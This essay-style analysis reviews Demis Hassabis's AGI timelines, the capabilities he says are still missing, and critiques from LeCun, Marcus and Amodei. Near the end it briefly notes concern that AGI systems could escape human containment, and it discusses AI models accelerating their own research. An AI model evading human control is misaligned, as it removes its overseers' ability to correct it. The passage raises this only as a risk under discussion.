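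For Hassabis's student, four years of full-time study is about 6,000 hours, or 500 times Opus 4.6's horizon. Reaching that length would take nine doublings, or a little over three years at 129 days each, so a rough extrapolation puts it in the spring of 2029. The 95% range for the doubling time gives dates between August 2028 and December 2029. This is close to Hassabis's October window, but it assumes that a trend measured on tasks lasting hours will continue for tasks lasting years.

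It also equates a long task with a long plan. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its researchers found that agents did worse on messier work. A student chooses the goal, waits years for the result and deals with other people along the way. To match the ability Hassabis describes, an agent would need to pursue a loosely stated goal for months and abandon a failing approach without being told to.

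### World models

A world model lets a system predict the results of its actions. A robot with a good one could simulate several ways of picking up a glass, reject those that would drop it, and carry out the best. A more accurate model also leaves the system fewer possibilities to consider. Hassabis told Patel that a traditional chess program might examine millions of positions before a move, AlphaZero tens of thousands and a human grandmaster only a few hundred, because the grandmaster has the richest model of the game.

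Video is a promising source of such models, since text leaves out much of how objects move and feel. To continue a clip of a ball rolling off a table, a network has to learn something about gravity. Google's video generator, Veo, produces realistic scenes of ten or twenty seconds, including liquids and reflections that look right to the naked eye. Genie generates a world that also responds to a user's actions in real time. This matters for planning, which requires predicting the effects of one's own choices. On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Hassabis described putting SIMA, an agent that plays video games, inside worlds that Genie was generating. Genie could in principle supply an endless series of training tasks.

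Their physics is still approximate. Hassabis said on the podcast that the generated worlds look realistic at a glance but are not accurate enough for robotics, and that an agent trained in them could learn false physics. His team was using game engines, whose physics is very accurate, to build simple tests such as balls rolling down tracks, and was checking whether the models had captured Newton's laws exactly. In the interview that 图灵人工智能 published in June 2026, he said these tests were still being built and gave no scores.

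Hassabis argues that a system able to generate a realistic world must in some sense have understood it. That conclusion is too generous when people judge realism by eye, because a ball can look convincing while falling at slightly the wrong speed. Small errors also accumulate when a planner uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. It would be better evidence if the model correctly predicted what happens in physical set-ups it had never seen, and robots then carried out plans made inside the model. Even then, a simulator of balls and liquids would not help the student much, because choosing a degree requires a model of universities and employers. A system might learn that better from text than from video.

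### Consistent reasoning

Hassabis now mostly criticizes models' reasoning for being unreliable. On the podcast he again contrasted their Olympiad gold medals with their elementary mistakes, and added that they could not play a decent game of chess. He thought models were perhaps halfway to using their thinking time well, for example to check an answer before giving it.

The failures have several causes. A language model receives text in chunks that are often whole words, so it may miscount the letters in a word because it never processes them separately. It also calculates a probability for each possible next chunk, which doesn't measure confidence in the whole statement. Language models often give an answer when they should indicate uncertainty, whereas AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a predicted protein.

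METR's results for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, quantify the unevenness. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the consistent failures. Some of the failed tasks may have been harder, though, because the time a human needs is an imperfect measure of difficulty.

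Newer models have much longer horizons, but a longer horizon at 50% reliability could still come with the same pattern on harder tasks. According to AI Positive's *Decoding DeepMind's Vision*, Hassabis's standard for success is that ordinary users should have trouble finding a trivial flaw in the system. A model could meet that standard and still make mistakes, as long as finding them took effort or expertise.

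### Invention

In January 2026 AI systems were solving some of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve", because this was far from true invention or from what Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, could have done. As in his definition of AGI, he is distinguishing between proving a conjecture and proposing one. Someone proving a conjecture starts with an exact statement, and a computer can check the finished proof. Proposing a good one requires seeing that a question is worth asking before anyone knows the answer.

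The results of autumn 2026 were far bigger than those Erdős problems. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used heavy AI assistance to prove that this can happen without any outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

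Two more results came in December. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an internal Anthropic model settled that problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, in a five-page paper. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a result GeekRadar covered in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

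People had posed each question long before, so all of these results fall on the proving side of Hassabis's line, but they make the line harder to draw. The two December results are counterexamples, and finding them meant constructing objects that nobody had seen (an operator and a family of "exotic" spheres). A five-page answer to a question that had resisted experts for decades also suggests a new idea more than a lot of calculation. "Far, far from" invention was a fair description of the Erdős solutions, but it is too dismissive of these results.

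The Navier–Stokes result is less clear evidence of machine invention because the origin of its method is disputed. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a central idea that people supplied.

None of these systems proposed the conjecture it settled, let alone a theory of nature. In the June interview, Hassabis suggested that, short of a full Einstein test, he would be impressed by a new extension of string theory or a hypothesis about dark matter that physicists found worth testing. The equivalent in mathematics would be a model-generated conjecture that specialists chose to spend years on.

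### The six capabilities in late 2026

| Capability | Best evidence | State |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | A model improved its own weights in the laboratory; agents in use learn through notes and context | Missing from released models |
| Memory | Full histories usually beat selective memory systems | Partial; selection is poor |
| Long-term planning | Even odds on software tasks of 12 hours or more | Strong over hours, unproven over months |
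| World models | Veo and Genie produce convincing scenes | Partial; physics too inexact for robotics |
| Consistent reasoning | Olympiad gold medals alongside elementary mistakes | Better, still uneven |
| Invention | Proofs and counterexamples for famous open problems | Proving is very strong; proposing major theories is undemonstrated |

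## Judging the claim that one or two breakthroughs remain, and the responses to his forecasts

Hassabis does not expect each missing capability to need its own breakthrough. In April 2026 The Decoder reported that AGI still required several major advances and listed four, from continual learning to consistency, while Hassabis himself was counting one or two big ideas. Both counts can be right, because a single method for storing new experience in a network without damaging old skills might provide continual learning and much of memory, and steady improvement might provide the rest.

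### How the claim has changed

Hassabis reserves the word "breakthrough" for rare advances on the scale of AlphaGo or the transformer, as he told Axios in *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). He said smaller innovations happen all the time, including in scaling, and that he was not counting those. The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all current language models. It compares all the words in a passage with each other at once instead of reading them in order, which made it practical to train much larger models.

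In July 2025 he told Fridman it was "kind of 50/50" whether AGI needed new ideas or scaling would be enough. DeepMind was pursuing both, with about half its resources on new ideas. In September, at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he said he would bet on one or two missing breakthroughs and expected them within about five years, according to the transcript in Singju Post's *Demis Hassabis on AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He gave Axios the same number in December. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that, if pushed, he would side with those who think scaling is not enough. But in April he was back to "about 50-50" in an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, which StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026) transcribes. He said that if any big ideas were still missing, there were no more than one or two.

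It is unclear whether Hassabis gave a higher number of breakthroughs in 2024. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis explains what needs to happen* (2024) covers an October talk in which he put AGI a decade away. It lists six traits the next systems would need, including planning, memory and tool use, but gives no such number. So there is no firm basis for saying that the count has fallen because some breakthroughs have already happened.

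| Date | Are breakthroughs needed? | AGI estimate on the same occasion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 50/50 | Even odds by 2030 | Fridman |
| September 2025 | Would bet on one or two | Five to ten years | Singju Post |
| December 2025 | Guesses one or two | Five to ten years | Axios |
| January 2026 | Probably, if pushed | Five to ten years | Kantrowitz |
| April 2026 | About 50/50, and at most two | Around 2030 | StationLM |

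Hassabis said five to ten years when he leaned towards thinking AGI needed a breakthrough, and about 2030 when he thought the odds were even. This suggests that he bases his dates on a view about the research.

But another conversation from January 2026, a Davos discussion between Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weakens the pattern. In the transcript published by the World Economic Forum, the moderator reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. Hassabis replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline" and later described it as five to ten years, although the two estimates don't match if taken literally.

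### Two different 50% estimates

Hassabis has used "50%" for two separate questions: whether AGI will exist by 2030, and whether it needs a new idea. The answers are connected, but neither determines the other. The chance of AGI by 2030 is an average over two cases:

P(by 2030) = P(scaling suffices) × P(by 2030 if scaling suffices) + P(idea needed) × P(by 2030 if idea needed)

The following numbers are illustrative, since Hassabis has not published such a breakdown. Suppose that scaling suffices with probability one half and would then bring AGI by 2030 with probability 70%. For the total to be 50%, the chance *x* in the other case must satisfy

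0.5 = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × *x*, so *x* = 0.3

With an even split, the two chances must add up to 100%. Someone who gives an undiscovered idea only a 10% chance of delivering AGI by 2030 would have to give scaling a 90% chance of doing so if scaling is enough.

By the same numbers, if 2030 passes without AGI, the probability that a new idea was needed rises from 50% to 70% (0.35 divided by 0.5). This would support the breakthrough claim, but not strongly.

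The October 2026 estimate is harder to reconcile with an even split. If "two to three years" means at least even odds by October 2029, and the split is still even, the two chances must again add up to at least 100%, but over a shorter period. If the chance of finding the idea and making it work within three years is 20%, the chance that scaling, if sufficient, produces AGI in the same time must be at least 80%. Hassabis may instead now think a breakthrough is less likely to be necessary, which would fit his remark to Axios in May about growing confidence in the technical path.

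### Why a breakthrough is hard to date

Researchers can extrapolate the results of scaling because performance has tended to improve fairly smoothly with computing power, but they have no similar trend for predicting new ideas. Catastrophic forgetting, the main obstacle to continual learning, has been a recognised problem since 1989, and researchers cannot tell from that history whether a solution is one year away or twenty. A good idea also takes time to develop. More than five years passed between the transformer paper and ChatGPT's release, although a laboratory would probably move faster now.

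Hassabis's own examples give a rough idea of the rate. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the transformer followed in 2017, which makes two breakthroughs in about a decade. Suppose, again for illustration, that ideas of this size arrive at random at an average of one every five years. The chances over three years would be

at least one: 1 − e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.45

at least two: 1 − 1.6 × e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.12

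So needing two breakthroughs instead of one cuts the chance by almost three quarters. The real rate may be higher, because far more people and money are now in the field and laboratories know which capabilities they are looking for. But the new idea would have to be the right one, and developers would still have to build it into a large model.

The claim is also very hard to refute, because Hassabis gave even odds that scaling would be enough and predicted that AGI would otherwise need one or two new ideas. Only a need for three or more would contradict him, and even then people could describe several ideas as parts of one. The line between a breakthrough and ordinary progress is also vague. He told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation", and in the StationLM transcript he suggests that "one or two tweaks" might fix the gaps in models' reasoning. He told Axios that he expected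 people to see the need for breakthroughs when they looked back, which means deciding what counts as a breakthrough afterwards.

Even odds are a reasonable way to express ignorance, so the claim isn't dishonest, but they give readers little to act on, and Hassabis gives no argument for the limit of two. One way to test the claim would be to compare a system that uses a new idea with one that lacks it but has far more computing power. If the second system performed as well, the new idea would reduce the computing power needed but wouldn't be necessary.

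### LeCun and Marcus on the limits of current methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate, because a language model writes one chunk of text at a time. If each chunk has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* chunks stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, this probability is 37% for a thousand chunks and almost zero for ten thousand.

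The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Models that check their work violate both assumptions, and the long proofs of autumn 2026 would have been practically impossible if the formula applied to them. But self-correction is still inconsistent. Hassabis told Y Combinator that a model playing chess would sometimes recognise a move as a blunder, fail to find anything better, and play it anyway.

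LeCun's argument about data has held up better. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly two megabytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large language model, but the child learns how objects behave by observing them rather than from written descriptions. LeCun wants systems to learn from video by predicting abstract features of what comes next, because he thinks predicting every pixel wastes effort on detail that doesn't matter.

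Hassabis agrees that AGI needs a world model, but he expects it to be combined with a language model, not to replace one. He told Kantrowitz that he was sure large foundation models would be a key component of AGI, and that the only debate was whether they were "a key component or the only component". His evidence is mainly the progress these models have made. That progress can't show that they will be enough for AGI, but it is a good reason to doubt that they will prove useless.

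DeepMind's video models also count against part of LeCun's view. Hassabis told Fridman that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a system to need a body, or at least simulated actions, to learn intuitive physics, but Veo had learned a good deal of it from videos by generating pixels. Its physics is still too inexact for robots, so the result does not settle which kind of prediction is better for planning.

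The two men also disagree about the goal. LeCun argued in December 2025 that general intelligence does not exist, because human abilities are highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that no finite system can be best at everything, but that a brain can in principle learn almost anything.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has made a different criticism since the 1990s, that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples but become unreliable on others. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it answered 1110. Because every example ended in 0, the network had learned to make the last digit 0, whereas a person would have seen that the rule was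 to copy. Marcus thinks that enormous training sets make this weakness harder to notice but don't remove it. He would combine networks with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to any input.

Much like Marcus, Hassabis complains that models fail elementary mathematics when someone rewords the question. He is also open to Marcus's remedy of hybrid systems, since he would accept one as AGI. They disagree mainly about time. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, two months after Hassabis's October window closes. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of Marcus's view, since the models solved problems whose answers were in no training set. The results are less of a problem for the view that progress needs hybrids, because the models could use symbolic proof checkers to detect exactly when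 they were wrong.

### Amodei and the research loop

Amodei thinks Hassabis is too cautious. In 2025 he had predicted that by 2026 or 2027 a model would be able to do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields. At Davos he said this would not turn out to be far off. He argues that models good at coding and AI research will help build their successors, which will be better still at both. He said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code themselves, and that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. He acknowledged that making chips and training models would limit the speed of this loop. He could imagine it taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

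Hassabis agreed that AI was speeding up coding and mathematics, where a system can quickly check whether an answer is right. In the natural sciences, checking an answer may require making a compound or running an experiment, and using robots brings the delays of physical hardware. He also said that AI might still lack one or two ingredients needed to invent theories. He thought it was still unknown whether the loop could close without a human in it, and that closing it in some fields might require AGI.

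Both men treated this as the crux. Amodei said their difference came down to "how fast you close the loop on coding", and conceded that Hassabis might be right. He also said he would prefer Hassabis's dates because they would leave more time to deal with the risks.

Hassabis's point about verification is weaker for AI research than for chemistry. A researcher can test a new network design on a computer and easily measure whether it predicts text better than the old one. But the benefits of some ideas appear only in large models, and testing those takes computing power, which Hassabis called the big bottleneck in his 20VC interview. And a proper test of continual learning may take months.

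### Whether AI could find the missing idea

Hassabis distinguishes hill climbing from leaps. A hill-climbing system makes many small changes to a method and keeps those that help, until few improvements remain. A leap starts a new method with more room to improve. AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose and refine programs, used hill climbing to find faster ways to multiply matrices. Hassabis told Fridman that an instruction such as "make a better version of yourself" was too vague for it. He doubted that such a system could have invented the transformer in 2017, and said no system had unequivocally shown leaps of that size.

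That was in July 2025. The counterexamples of December 2026 are better candidates, but they also answered precisely stated questions. "Find a way for a network to keep learning" is closer to the vague instructions Hassabis had in mind, though researchers could narrow it by choosing a benchmark and a limit on forgetting.

METR measured the faster kind of progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published in November. With access to internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

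This evidence strongly supports Amodei's mechanism and nearer dates in general. It is weaker evidence about breakthroughs, because hill climbing works best on well-specified tasks. Suppose AGI would have taken four more years, two of engineering and two of waiting for an idea. Doubling the speed of the engineering alone would cut the total to three years. The total would fall further if faster experiments also shortened the search for the idea, which is plausible because researchers could try many more candidates. If scaling is enough, all four years would be engineering, and the total would fall to two.

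### How others received the dates

Hassabis long had a reputation for restraint. Kantrowitz introduced the January 2025 interview by calling him "refreshingly measured" and quick to criticise people who hype AI for business reasons. Two months later, Asia Business Daily's *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years"* noted that his estimate was later than those of other technology executives.

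The praise was fair only by comparison with his rivals. In the interview that Kantrowitz called measured, Hassabis predicted that a system able to invent theories as Einstein did would exist within three to five years, which is bold by any other standard. The gap between his forecasts and his rivals' has also shrunk. At Davos, Amodei suggested that AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, or a little longer. Hassabis's range that week began four years after Amodei's, but the range he gave in October begins only 21 months after Amodei's Davos range does.

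Others thought he was exaggerating all along. PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* called him "perhaps all too optimistic" for saying five to ten years. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* is more specific. It calls it remarkable that he listed fundamental abilities AI lacked and immediately said AGI was three to five years away. It adds that many such predictions have passed without coming true. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

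The objection is fair, because he has never explained how long each missing ability should take. His list has not shrunk much since. In April 2026, according to the StationLM transcript, he still counted long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory and consistency as unsolved. Simon's failed forecast is a reason for caution about all such forecasts, but it is weaker evidence against this one because Simon had nothing like today's systems to extrapolate from.

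Hassabis told the All-In Summit that current models were too uneven to count as "PhD intelligences". Windows Central's *Google DeepMind CEO dismisses claims of PhD-level AI as nonsense* suggested in September 2025 that he might have had "a change of heart", but he had been saying much the same since at least January that year.

The complaint that he is evasive was fairer in 2024 than it is now. In February 2024, he declined to give Patel specific numbers. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, records him saying that nobody knows how to contain an AGI. The note-taker thought this suggested he was worried about systems escaping human control, but noted that he did not say so explicitly. Since 2025 he has given many dated estimates and, to Fridman, a probability. He is still vague about how likely AGI is within his latest range and what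 would count as a breakthrough.

Reactions to the October 2026 estimate mostly treated it as a reversal. 24matins called it a "virage", or change of course, and asked whether society was ready. 澎湃新闻 described it as his most urgent forecast so far. It does leave the fewest years remaining, but the range he gave in January 2025 started at a date nine months earlier. 程 joked that the AGI next door, at OpenAI, had already arrived the month before, and that Hassabis's version seemed to be on a different timeline. The joke is fair, since the two companies were using different definitions. Hassabis was also speaking in a friendly setting, as The Wall Street Journal's magazine was honouring him as its technology innovator of the year, according to 澎湃新闻.

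Commercial interest is harder to assess. Predicting that AGI will come early helps an AI company attract money and staff, and Hassabis has used this kind of argument against his rivals. When Kantrowitz asked about advertising in chatbots, Hassabis said that actions speak louder than words and wondered why a company that believed AGI was around the corner would bother with ads. The same test gives no clear result for him. His estimates moved earlier in spring 2026, and Isomorphic Labs completed its funding round that May. But he made his largest claim in October, five months after the round was completed.

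The breakthrough claim serves Hassabis's interests more directly. If AGI needs new ideas, the laboratory with the best research record has an advantage over those that mainly scale. He told Fridman that Google and DeepMind had produced 80% to 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and that he would back his own team to make the next one. This self-interest is a reason to discount his confidence about who will find the missing idea. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an idea is missing, because Marcus, who runs no competing laboratory, also thinks scaling will not be enough.
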